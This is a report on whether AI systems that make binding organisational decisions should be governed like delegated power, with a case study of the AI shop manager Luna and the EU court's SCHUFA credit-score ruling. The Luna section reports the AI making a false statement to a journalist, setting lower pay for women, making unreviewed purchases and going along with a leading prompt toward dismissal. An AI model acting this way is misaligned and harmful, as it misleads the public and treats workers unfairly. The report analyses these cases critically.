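# Whether binding decisions by AI in organisations should be governed as delegated power

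## Decisions that bind and advice that persuades

Power is delegated when one person or body gives another the authority to make decisions within limits, but remains answerable for how that authority is used. A board delegates when it lets a manager hire staff, and a minister delegates when she lets an official grant permits. Law and management practice attach conditions to this. The delegator must have held the power in the first place, the recipient must stay within its limits, and somebody must answer for the result. People affected by a decision can often ask for reasons or appeal. Organisations now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions that managers and officials used to make, such as who works when or who gets credit. Whether the same conditions should apply to these systems depends on what their outputs require of the people who receive them.

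A shop could use an AI system to plan its week in two ways. In the first, the system tells a shop assistant that she works on Saturday from nine to five, and the shop requires staff to work the shifts the system sends. In the second, the system sends the same line to the manager as a suggestion, and the manager decides. The software and the roster could be the same in both cases. But the manager can ignore the suggestion without explaining why to anyone, while an assistant who ignores the message misses a shift she was required to work.

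A decision is *binding* when those who must carry it out have to treat it as settled, whether or not it convinces them. *Power*, in the narrow sense used from here on, is the capacity to make binding decisions within an organisation. *Influence* is the capacity to change what people decide by persuading them, leaving them free to refuse. A system has power if it rosters the assistant directly, and influence if it makes suggestions to the manager. The *implementer* is the person or system that must carry out a decision, and an *affected person* is someone whose position the decision changes. The assistant is both, because she has to work the shift and it takes up her Saturday. If the system tells a security guard to turn a customer away, the guard is the implementer and the customer is the affected person.

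Everyday usage is looser than this, and so is much of political science. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) collects some of the broader definitions. Thomas Hobbes counted eloquence and riches as power. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By that definition, an AI that talks the manager out of her own roster has power over her. The definition is useful for explaining why things turned out as they did, but less useful for deciding what safeguards to build, because people don't need authorisation to make a suggestion and can't appeal against one. A very persuasive system could still do more damage than any rostering tool, and persuasive systems may need their own rules, for instance on accuracy or manipulation.

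### Parsons on power and influence

The narrow distinction has a well-developed source in sociology. Talcott Parsons, in *Sobre el Concepto de Influencia*, the Spanish translation of a paper he published in English in 1963, uses two variables to sort the ways one party can get another to do something. The first is the channel, which is whether the party works on the other's situation or on the other's intentions. The second is whether the consequence on offer is an advantage or a disadvantage. Combining the two gives four methods, and Parsons pairs each with a "medium", a general-purpose means of using that method across a whole society. The Saturday shift can illustrate all four.

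| | Through the assistant's situation | Through her intentions |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantage** | Inducement: extra pay for Saturday (medium: money) | Persuasion: reasons why Saturday would suit her (medium: influence) |
| **Disadvantage** | Deterrence: a duty to work Saturday, with a penalty for staying away (medium: power) | Activation of commitments: a reminder that she promised (medium: generalised commitments) |

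Parsons places power in the "deterrence" cell but thinks it wrong to define power as a general means of deterring people. He sees it as a capacity to get people to perform their obligations for the sake of effective collective action. The holder of power imposes a penalty only when forced to.

He explains the reserve by comparing power to money. A dollar has no use in itself; people accept it because they expect others to accept it. Gold can back a currency, but if everyone insisted on converting it into gold, the currency would lose the freedom of exchange that makes it worth having. Physical force backs power in much the same way, as the deterrent of last resort. Control of force alone cannot secure compliance across a large web of obligations, any more than a stock of gold can create a productive economy. A shop that had to threaten dismissal over every shift would be relying on its reserve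 and could not keep operating that way for long.

Most of the time, legitimation secures compliance that would otherwise require force. By legitimation Parsons means that people accept, because of values they hold, that the holder of a position may make decisions of a given kind. Within limits, the holder is authorised to make decisions that bind other people and the collective as a whole. In an election, which is his example, each vote is a small exercise of power, and under the electoral rules the votes together determine who takes office, which binds even those who voted the other way. *On the Concept of Political Power*, the companion paper of 1963, includes both legitimation and enforcement in its definition of power. Power secures the performance of binding obligations when those obligations draw legitimacy from collective goals and everyone presumes that refusal will meet with enforcement,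 so a bare threat of superior force does not count as power.

Influence works by giving reasons. The simplest reasons are facts. Parsons imagines, for example, a middle-aged man who refuses to make a will until his doctor tells him that he has an incurable cancer and a few months to live. Influence in the full sense can also move people who have not checked the facts, and perhaps could not, because they trust the speaker's competence or reputation. The paper's English abstract, *The Concept of Influence*, traces this trust back to close-knit groups, in which people most readily believe someone who is "one of us".

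A manager may trust an AI system enough to adopt its roster every week without checking it, because it has been right before. On Parsons's account, that is still influence. It would become power if she were obliged to accept the roster and would breach that obligation by refusing.

### Keeping legitimacy out of the definition

Parsons's critics focused on the role he gave to legitimacy. Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, rejects Parsons's comparison of power with money. Chazel sees power as a concrete capacity that rests on the mastery of force and exists before anyone lawfully recognises it, whereas Parsons treats it as symbolic and necessarily legitimate. Chazel also argues that power creates its own relation, between superior and subordinate, rather than being an instrument that people use within other kinds of relations.

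Other critics agreed in part. Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, judges Parsons's treatment of power at least as partisan as the coercion theory it was meant to replace, because it sets most of the disputed issues aside. Baldwin (1971), in *Money and Power*, objects that Parsons turns power into a thing people possess and spend, when most theorists had come to treat it as a relation between people. Baldwin argues that money is a resource, and that the proper economic counterpart of political power is purchasing power, which needs a seller as well as a buyer. Yet in *The Institutionalization of Authority*, part of his introduction to a translation of Max Weber, Parsons had himself complained of a "utopianism" in social thought that played down authority, coercion and physical force.

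Chazel's objection is right on the point that matters here. Suppose a deputy manager with no authority over rosters connects the scheduling system to the staff phones and tells everyone to obey it. People do, and anyone who disobeys loses shifts. If power had to be legitimate by definition, this system would have none, and the argument for limiting its power would fail in the case where limits are most obviously missing.

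The remedy is to keep Parsons's contrast between obligation and persuasion but drop the requirement of legitimacy. A decision then binds if the people who implement it must treat it as settled, which is a question of fact about the organisation. Whether it *ought* to bind is a separate question. David Beetham supports this separation in *The Legitimation of Power*, where he argues that legitimacy is more than subjective acquiescence. A roster does not become legitimate just because staff have stopped complaining about it. Legitimacy can also exist without the power to bind, as it does for a properly appointed adviser.

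A binding decision needs a standing practice behind it, not just a threat, but the practice need not be justified. This answers the objection that "must" reintroduces legitimacy. A robber's victim must, in some sense, hand over the wallet, yet it would be odd to say that the robber's demand binds, because no standing practice supports it. In the shop, supervisors record absences, payroll follows the roster, and colleagues expect the assistant on Saturday because she is on it. An observer can describe that practice without approving of it. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, and a new system that staff only partly obey would be a borderline case.

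### Obedience and who really decides

The German sociologist Weber drew a similar distinction by looking at the person who obeys. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he defines power broadly as the chance of carrying out one's own will even against resistance, but considers this concept too shapeless for most purposes. His narrower concept, usually translated as domination or authority, is the chance that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. In his sense, people obey when they treat the content of a command as their own rule of conduct because it is a command, regardless of what they think of its merits. In modern bureaucracies, he adds, people owe this obedience to an impersonal order of rules and offices, and to an individual official only within the limits of the office.

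Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist, described how authority works in ordinary office life in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). A subordinate accepts authority when he bases his own conduct on another person's decision without re-examining its merits. He may think the decision wise or foolish, but he suspends judgement for the time being. He does so only within what Simon calls a zone of acceptance. Outside that zone he will refuse, and its width depends partly on the sanctions available. Persuasion differs because a persuaded person ends up convinced of the decision's merits.

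Simon also noticed that authority in his sense can run upwards. An executive who leaves the choice of filing cabinets to a secretary and accepts her recommendation without looking into it has accepted the secretary's authority. If the AI system takes the secretary's place, the contrast between the two shops becomes less clear. The manager who approves every roster without checking it remains free to refuse, so the system has only influence over her. Yet the assistant receives a binding roster whose content the system chose.

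An economic model separates the two layers. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a principal and an agent must pick one of several projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start. The principal learns the payoffs with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*, and finding out takes effort. If the principal has learned them, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If she has not and the agent has, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly among the rest would on average be worse. His favourite brings her only a fraction α of *B* in expectation, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her own effort she can therefore expect

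*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α*·B*

and the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. To illustrate with invented numbers, a manager who properly examines one roster in ten, using a system that has a workable proposal 95 times in a hundred, keeps all of the formal authority. The system's choice goes through in about 86 cases out of a hundred (0.9 × 0.95).

The model also shows that deferring can be rational. A principal who checks everything discourages the agent from finding anything out, since she will overrule him whenever she is informed. Handing over formal authority gives the agent more initiative but reduces the principal's control. This point about initiative transfers poorly to software, which has no effort to withhold in the sense the model needs, but the account of overload transfers well. The more subordinates a principal supervises, the less she knows about each choice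 and the more real authority moves downwards, as when a regional manager approves the rosters of forty shops in one morning.

*Nominal review*, at the far end, is approval by a human who lacks the information, time or freedom to refuse. The human signature adds nothing, and the system has in substance made the decision that reaches the implementer. High approval rates alone do not prove that review is nominal. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) discusses what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions: a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass does not have power over Congress merely because all of them pass. A system tuned to a manager's known preferences could likewise win her approval every time without controlling her. Distinguishing this from nominal review requires evidence about what happens when someone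 says no.

### Three things "binding" can mean

The word covers three different effects, and a single AI decision can have any combination of them.

One way a decision can bind an organisation is by changing its legal duties. If a shop's AI system accepts a supplier's offer and the law attributes the acceptance to the shop, the shop owes the price without anyone there having to act.

In the second sense, a decision binds because an internal rule requires implementers to comply. The Saturday roster binds in this way because the shop says it does and acts accordingly. Such a rule can operate without legal force. If the roster exceeded the lawful limit on working hours, the assistant would have no valid duty to work the excess, but the shop might still mark her absent. She would face much the same practical pressure to comply, at least until she got legal help.

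The third is automatic execution. A *self-executing decision* is one that software carries out directly, with no separate person who could refuse to implement it. For example, the system might dock an hour's pay through payroll or cancel a door pass at midnight. The affected person may learn of the decision only from its effects. Such a decision can take effect even when no legal right or internal rule supports it, for instance when the system cancels a pass by mistake.

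The classic accounts of power do not easily cover automatic execution. Parsons treats compulsion as a limiting case, in which one party arranges the situation so that the other can only comply. Bachrach and Baratz go further and classify such cases as force. In their view, power exists only if there is a conflict of interests or values and the weaker party gives way for fear of losing something it values more than what it would gain by refusing. Power therefore requires a threat that the weaker party understands and a choice about whether to comply, whereas under force the stronger party decides. A sentry who orders a deaf man to halt has no power over him, because the man cannot hear the order, and once the sentry shoots, the man has no choice left.

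This report counts a self-executing decision, one that the software carries out itself, as binding. It would be strange for a concept used in governance to exclude the most complete kind of control. Staff who carry out decisions are a check on them, though sometimes a poor one, and self-execution removes that check. For example, a payroll clerk who must dock someone's pay can notice a misplaced decimal point.

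Bachrach and Baratz also differ from the definition used here by making power depend on why a person obeys. They imagine a man in uniform who stops when a sentry levels a gun at him. If he stops from fear, the sentry has exercised power. If he stops because he is a trained soldier who fully accepts that one obeys sentries, there is no conflict and the sentry has not exercised power. But a person's motives can change. The assistant may work Saturday for the money one week and from fear of losing her job the next. Rules about who may set the roster can hardly depend on which motive she has that week, and on the definition used here the roster binds her in both weeks.

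### Delegation and what it commits people to

*Delegation* is the transfer of a limited power to decide by someone who holds it, remains answerable for how it is used and can take it back. People cannot delegate a power they never had, and if they hand one over with no means of taking it back, they have given it away. Someone who hands over a power and disclaims the results is trying to keep the convenience of delegation while avoiding the responsibility that comes with it.

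The *grant* is the recorded act of delegation. It specifies who delegates what, to which system, within what limits and for how long. In the shop's grant, the manager, acting for the owner, might let the scheduling system set weekly shifts for the branch's twelve staff until the end of the year, up to 38 hours each and with at least a week's notice. The limits can be drafted using three dimensions of power that Bachrach and Baratz take from Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan: scope (which matters the power reaches), weight (how severely it affects them) and domain (how many people it covers). A traffic officer's power, for example, is limited in scope because it applies to a citizen only as a motorist. The shop's grant is narrow in scope and small in domain, though a few hours more or less a week may weigh heavily on someone paid by the hour.

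In the example, the manager received her power over the roster from the owner, so she is passing on a delegated power when she hands it to the system. This is called *sub-delegation*, and whether she may do it depends on the terms the owner gave her. People could easily fail to check those terms. One person might buy scheduling software and another might change a setting from "suggest" to "publish", and the system would then make binding decisions even though nobody had written a grant of that power.

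This report tests the thesis that if an AI system's decisions bind, those who set it up have the same duties as anyone who delegates power. They need a grant of power from someone entitled to make it, and they must set limits, give reasons for decisions, provide a way to appeal, and ensure *answerability*, the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Critics can reject the thesis in two ways. They can say that people always make the real decision, with software as their instrument. This is sometimes true, so it has to be settled by looking at cases. Or they can accept that the decisions bind but deny that anything follows about delegation, because a rostering system is equipment, and the law on employment, data protection and faulty products already deals with equipment that harms people. This second objection is harder to answer because much existing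 law does apply, and the thesis is useful only if it covers something that law misses.

The conditional does not imply that AI systems should make binding decisions. There may be powers that nobody should delegate to software on any terms. The conditional also does not release the makers of advisory systems from duties they may owe on other grounds.

### Why the system need not be conscious or a legal person

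An AI system can hold power without having a mind or legal personality, because whether a decision is binding, as defined above, depends on how the organisation requires implementers to treat it. Organisations already follow decisions by bodies that lack both. A hiring panel, for example, has no awareness apart from its members' and usually no legal personality, yet its choice binds the personnel department. Weber's point about offices is similar, since what an official thinks or feels has no bearing on whether the official's stamp counts.

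A red traffic light also binds drivers, but nobody speaks of delegating to it, because it has no discretion. Engineers fix in advance when the light changes, so the decision is theirs. The rostering system chooses among thousands of possible weekly rosters, and nobody who set it up picked the one it sends out or could easily have predicted it. The more discretion a system has, the more setting it up resembles handing a matter to a deputy.

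Bachrach and Baratz suggest a better objection. They require a conflict of interests or values between two or more persons or groups, and software is arguably neither. But there is such a conflict in the shop, between the business, which wants the Saturday covered and backs the roster with penalties, and the assistant, who had other plans. The system settles the terms of that conflict without being a party to it.

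The scheduling system's lack of personhood matters when something goes wrong. A deputy who abuses a delegated power can lose her job or have to pay damages, and that prospect keeps most deputies careful. The system has no job or money to lose, so if anyone is to answer for the roster, it has to be the manager who switched the system on, the owner who let her, or someone else the shop can name.

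## The shop manager Luna and the dismissal of an employee

In August 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco research company, announced that an AI manager had fired a human employee, the first case it knew of. The manager, Luna, runs a small shop called Andon Market, and the employee had repeatedly arrived late for shifts. According to the logs, humans played a much larger part in the dismissal than most news outlets suggested by attributing it to Luna. Luna had more power over matters that drew less attention, such as working hours, leave and purchases.

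### The shop and its manager

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in 2023. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, states the goal of building autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that human oversight provides a mirage. The company had earlier worked with the AI developer Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Anthropic's Claude models ran small office shops.

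Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, which also runs on Claude models, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. The company told Luna to open a store and turn a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna chose the stock (books, candles, prints, games), set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna works through email, a phone line and security cameras, so it needs people to unlock the door and fill the shelves.

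Those people take instructions from Luna, but Andon Labs is their legal employer. The lab guarantees their pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. A monitoring program compares Luna's behaviour with its written instructions and alerts the lab to breaches. Lab staff can then intervene over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Petersson has said the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. But Fortune (2026) reports that he also describes the lab's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers".

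Petersson's description implies that Luna decides and the lab can veto the decision. Luna may instead propose and leave the decision to the lab. The arrangement may also differ between dismissing an employee and setting a rota.

### How the dismissal came about

Luna wrote an employee handbook after someone asked whether the store had any basic workplace rules. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that under the attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to fewer hours or dismissal. TechFeed, in a Japanese summary of a report by The Decoder, adds that Luna wrote the handbook six days before hiring the employee it would later apply to.

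That employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. One Sunday, working alone, they opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day they told Luna they would arrive at 10:45, and Luna replied that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet between ten and eleven, but they clocked in at 11:08. Luna issued no warnings and, by TechFeed's account, formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

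The lab's explanation is that the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory. A language model works from a limited amount of text at a time. Once a document falls outside that text, the model has to look it up again, and Luna did not do this until somebody told it to.

Someone at Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a documented verbal warning about punctuality and accurate timekeeping. It advised against dismissal for the moment, "given there's no prior formal step on file", but offered to go further if the lab saw reasons to which it was giving too little weight.

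The lab then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian account of TIME's reporting, describes what came next. A manager at the lab brought up the constant lateness, said something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and asked Luna to consider whether the shop was really the right place for this person. Petersson later admitted that this was a leading question. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Luna had advised that a human should deliver the news in conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

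Luna had good reason to change its advice when told about the earlier conversations, since it had objected to dismissal because no previous step had been taken. A human adviser might well have done the same. The leading question is more troubling because it indicated which answer the manager expected. The lab supplied both the information and the question, so we cannot tell from the exchange how much each contributed. LobsterBlog argues that the manager made clear that termination was the desired outcome and that the model simply complied. The manager was certainly pushing towards dismissal, but this claim goes further than the wording supports, since the question left room for Luna to repeat its advice.

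### Conflicting accounts

Some reports give Luna a more active role. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says Luna offered escalating warnings and extra training over several months, and The Next Web reports much the same. This is hard to reconcile with Luna's own message that no formal step was on file. Reporters may have attributed to Luna the offline conversations that the lab mentioned. If Luna had worked through its own disciplinary policy before recommending dismissal, the outcome would have resulted more from Luna's actions and less from the lab's prompting.

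Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna went through the process of terminating and informing the employee. This could suggest that Luna told the employee itself, but Pirate Wires and The Next Web both contradict that reading. Luna may have planned the steps for a human to carry out.

Barmann also describes an incident in which the employee said they were going out to another store, and Luna ordered them to "STOP" because nobody else was in the shop. He presents this as part of the build-up to the dismissal, but Luna wrote in a log entry, which Mint quotes, that the incident reinforced "the separation already greenlit". The incident therefore came too late to be a reason for the decision. Luna addressed the entry to the "Board", its name for the people it reports to at the lab, and "greenlit" suggests that Luna was recording a dismissal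 somebody had approved.

Reports also differ on which model Luna was running on when it dismissed the employee. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, possibly because Luna ran on it earlier. Andon Labs' announcement on X, which NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces, names Claude Opus 4.8, and the lab is in the best position to know. Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 by the time of an incident in July, which News Anyway places after the dismissal. If that order is right, the dismissal happened in July at the latest, and the lab announced it some weeks later.

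"Luna" is the name of a role that several models have filled. Staff may notice little when the lab replaces one model with another, but within months a grant of authority to "Luna" could cover a system that nobody had assessed when the grant was written.

### Slow to fire and quick to hire

Andon Labs published its account on 14 August in a post called "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". News Anyway reports that the lab tested the decision by replaying the dismissal scenario with seven leading AI models. The lab wrote on X that most models would have done the same as Luna.

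How much the models' agreement shows depends on where the replay started. If they received the handbook reminder and the leading question, their agreement would show that they tend to go along with a manager who seems to want a dismissal. A replay starting from the first late arrival would test whether a model acts on lateness without being told to. The lab wrote that Luna had needed "a nudge", so the case offers no evidence that Luna would have acted alone. "Most" of the seven models could mean only four. The employee's record of 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts is also extreme, so agreement in this case would reveal little about how the models judge someone who is occasionally late.

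The July incident suggests that a newer model did not fix the slowness. An employee told Luna they would be half an hour late, went silent, and opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". On quick hiring, Barmann reports that Luna recommended replacing the dismissed employee with a candidate who was possibly under-qualified and had missed their first interview.

Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. The lab partly blames Luna's softness for the shop's finances, which fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. (The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the loss at $62,000 after four months, but may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss, which was about $39,000.)

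He has the opposite worry about the future. He says developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and if such models can also fire people, the result may be a future people do not want to live in. One shop is not enough evidence to judge how likely that is. But the lab can change the underlying model at any time, which is a reason not to treat Luna's leniency as a safeguard.

### Rotas, leave, purchases and hiring

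Luna needed less help with everyday decisions. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. Examples from that week included ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and changing employees' schedules, all without prior human approval. When a checkout tool broke, Luna referred the problem to the Board.

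A system's description of its own autonomy is weak evidence, and Luna's is weaker still because Luna has made a false statement about the shop. Moneywise reports that Luna told an NBC interviewer why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then sent an email admitting that the shop sold no tea. The shop's mistakes are better evidence of Luna's autonomy, because a human check would probably have caught many of them. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. It also granted days off even when this forced the shop to close.

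The leave decisions show that a binding decision can free someone from a duty as well as impose one. When Luna gave an employee a day off, the employee could stay at home and the shop had to manage without them. Luna's decisions on pay and workplace rules were also binding. SUCCESS reports that Luna set pay for female employees $2 an hour lower than for the man it hired. Luna also changed the handbook after camera footage showed an employee using a phone during a slow hour.

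Purchases are closer to self-executing decisions, since Luna had the card and could order directly from suppliers. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on the shop floor. Employees could object only after Luna had placed the order.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, managed by an AI called Mona, provides a contrast. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later displayed Mona's strangest orders on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. The staff were able to reject the cooking advice, but the purchase had taken effect before they could challenge it.

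Luna held about 20 job interviews of five to 15 minutes each, and offered some applicants work after a single call. It turned away computer science and physics students for lack of retail experience. These rejections were probably final, because they required no further action from anyone. Offers had to go through Andon Labs, the legal employer, which took on the people Luna chose. The proposed replacement for the dismissed employee seems to have been only a recommendation. Luna's power over hiring may therefore have been greater in April than in the summer, or greater over rejections than over appointments.

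A failed sale shows how much employees depended on permission. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty had no authorisation to accept cash or cards. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing before their mugs arrived broken.

### How far staff obeyed

Luna's power was less secure than this list suggests. The employee who later lost their job once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. When Luna ordered the employee to stay in the shop, the door camera soon showed the shop empty. The employee also ignored the rota on 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna forgave them, so the rota was close to optional.

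The standing practice that makes a rota binding had largely broken down for this employee, and the lab had to restore it. In Parsons's comparison of power with money, Luna could issue currency backed by the lab's gold. Other employees may have been more punctual, so the rota could still bind them.

One worker told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, since he had found his colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about Luna's failure to make money. Another worker, Felix Carson, told TIME that he found working for an AI deeply unpleasant and was there because he needed the job. He agreed that a human would probably have been quicker to dismiss the employee who had been late, but he still hoped that AI managers would not spread.

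The dismissed employee did not respond to TIME, which agreed with Andon Labs not to identify them. The public account therefore relies heavily on logs from the employer, which benefits from attention to its experiment. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool.

Luna was still in charge at the end of the year. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode of 2 December 2026, covers the fallout with the shop's employees and includes an interview with Luna. A photograph of the shop's screen shows the model's name as Claude Fable 5.2.

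### Who fired the employee?

If the lab had done nothing, a change to the rota would still have altered the employee's hours, but the recommendation to part ways would not have cost the employee their job. Petersson's description of a lab that merely declined to use its veto therefore fits the rota but not the dismissal, which required the lab to act. Luna had claimed in an April post that it could "technically" fire people, but in this case it gave advice and humans ended the employment.

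On the terms set out earlier, Luna had influence over the dismissal and power over rotas, leave, workplace rules and most purchases. Its power over hours and rules was patchy because it depended on enforcement, which Luna rarely attempted.

The evidence suggests that the human review was more than nominal and that Luna was not the real decision-maker. The lab's staff knew about conversations that Luna had no record of, and they had raised the question of the employee's future themselves. They were also free to refuse. In Aghion and Tirole's model they would be the informed principal, who has no need to defer to the agent. Luna's agreement may still have mattered. The lab was studying Luna's judgement, so Luna might have persuaded it to settle for a warning by insisting on one.

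The headlines leave all this out. TIME's story, by Perrigo, is titled *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026). An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes the case as the first known instance of an AI manager firing staff. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) calls it an apparent milestone in AI's evolution from workplace tool to boss. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* explains, despite its headline, that Luna did not independently fire anyone.

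The word "fired" does not distinguish between recommending a dismissal, deciding on it and carrying it out. Saying that Luna fired the employee makes it easy to miss that an identifiable employer asked the leading question, approved the answer and ended the job. Readers may also conclude that the remedy is to require human approval for dismissals, which this shop already had. Such a requirement would not have addressed the lower pay rates for women.

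## The German credit score that counted as a decision

Andon Labs was free to refuse Luna's recommendation to part ways with an employee. Under EU law, advice can count as a decision even when its recipient is free to refuse it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reached this result in December 2023 in a case about a German credit score.

### What Article 22 restricts

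The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process someone's data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Automated processing includes profiling, which uses personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will work or whether they will pay their debts.

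The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the article is worded as a right. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must at least be able to contest the decision, express their point of view and get a human at the controller to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same rights. Decisions may rest on sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, only if further conditions are met. The controller must also disclose that it uses automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

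Much of this resembles the conditions on delegated power, since it includes limits, reasons, a form of appeal and an organisation that answers for the result. But a delegate's authority comes from someone who already holds the power, whereas Article 22 also accepts the consent of the person affected. Article 22 also does not require a record of who inside the organisation authorised the system, or for how long. It covers only decisions about individuals, so purchases such as Mona's eggs fall outside it.

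### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells businesses how creditworthy consumers are. Its scores estimate, for example, how likely someone is to repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates a score by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has.

The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions about contracts.

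OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", but according to its preamble a decision "may include a measure", and the CJEU considered the concept broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all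 cases when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The CJEU asked whether the score was automated, so it did not have to establish whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's file. Human judgement at the bank matters only indirectly, because a bank that really formed its own view would not be drawing strongly on the score.

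The CJEU supported this reading by pointing to a gap in legal protection under the alternative. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and OQ could not demand an explanation from it. The bank's refusal might still fall under Article 22 if no human took part, but OQ could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

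The judgment left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores, so it did not itself outlaw credit scoring. The only provision that might authorise them requires, among other things, a scientifically recognised statistical method and forbids scores based exclusively on addresses. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision was enough, because it regulates the use of a score and not its production. If it was not enough, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring and would be breaching the prohibition.

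### When advice becomes a decision

Lawyers quickly saw that the ruling shifted attention from an output's form to its effect. A commentary in the National Law Review observes that a score can count as a decision without automatically leading to a refusal, as long as it makes the person ineligible in practice. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, now has a duty to comply. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do the preparatory work for other people's decisions.

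The ruling makes an adviser's legal position depend on what its customers do. Suppose an agency sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone who scores below 90 per cent, while the other reads each file and lends to a third of the people below that line. The agency has made a decision in the first case and probably not in the second, though its software did the same thing in both. The agency may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

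This is awkward for the agency but not obviously unfair. The agency sells scores for use in lending, and it can ask customers how they use them. It could also treat every score as a potential decision and prepare explanations. A contract forbidding banks to rely heavily on the score would do little to protect the agency if they did so anyway, because the CJEU's test concerns what happens in practice. SCHUFA's statement that its partners made the decisions did not help it.

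The finding that low scores almost always lead to refusal is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Some people with low scores have unpaid debts that a bank would have discovered for itself. Measuring the score's influence would require knowing how many of them the bank would have refused without seeing it. But the bank does not know how the score was calculated, which suggests that it defers to the agency. A loan officer who cannot see the factors or weights can decide how much to trust the score, but cannot re-examine its merits. In Simon's terms, an officer who follows it anyway has accepted the agency's authority.

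A more basic objection is that the CJEU inferred too much from the gap in protection. The gap shows that someone should owe OQ an explanation and that the agency is best placed to give it, but not that a score is a decision. A legislature could fill the gap by requiring lenders to obtain an explanation from the agency and pass it on. A probability of repayment does not settle who gets a loan, since the bank still has to choose how much risk to accept. However, the CJEU was interpreting an existing law and could not write a new duty for lenders.

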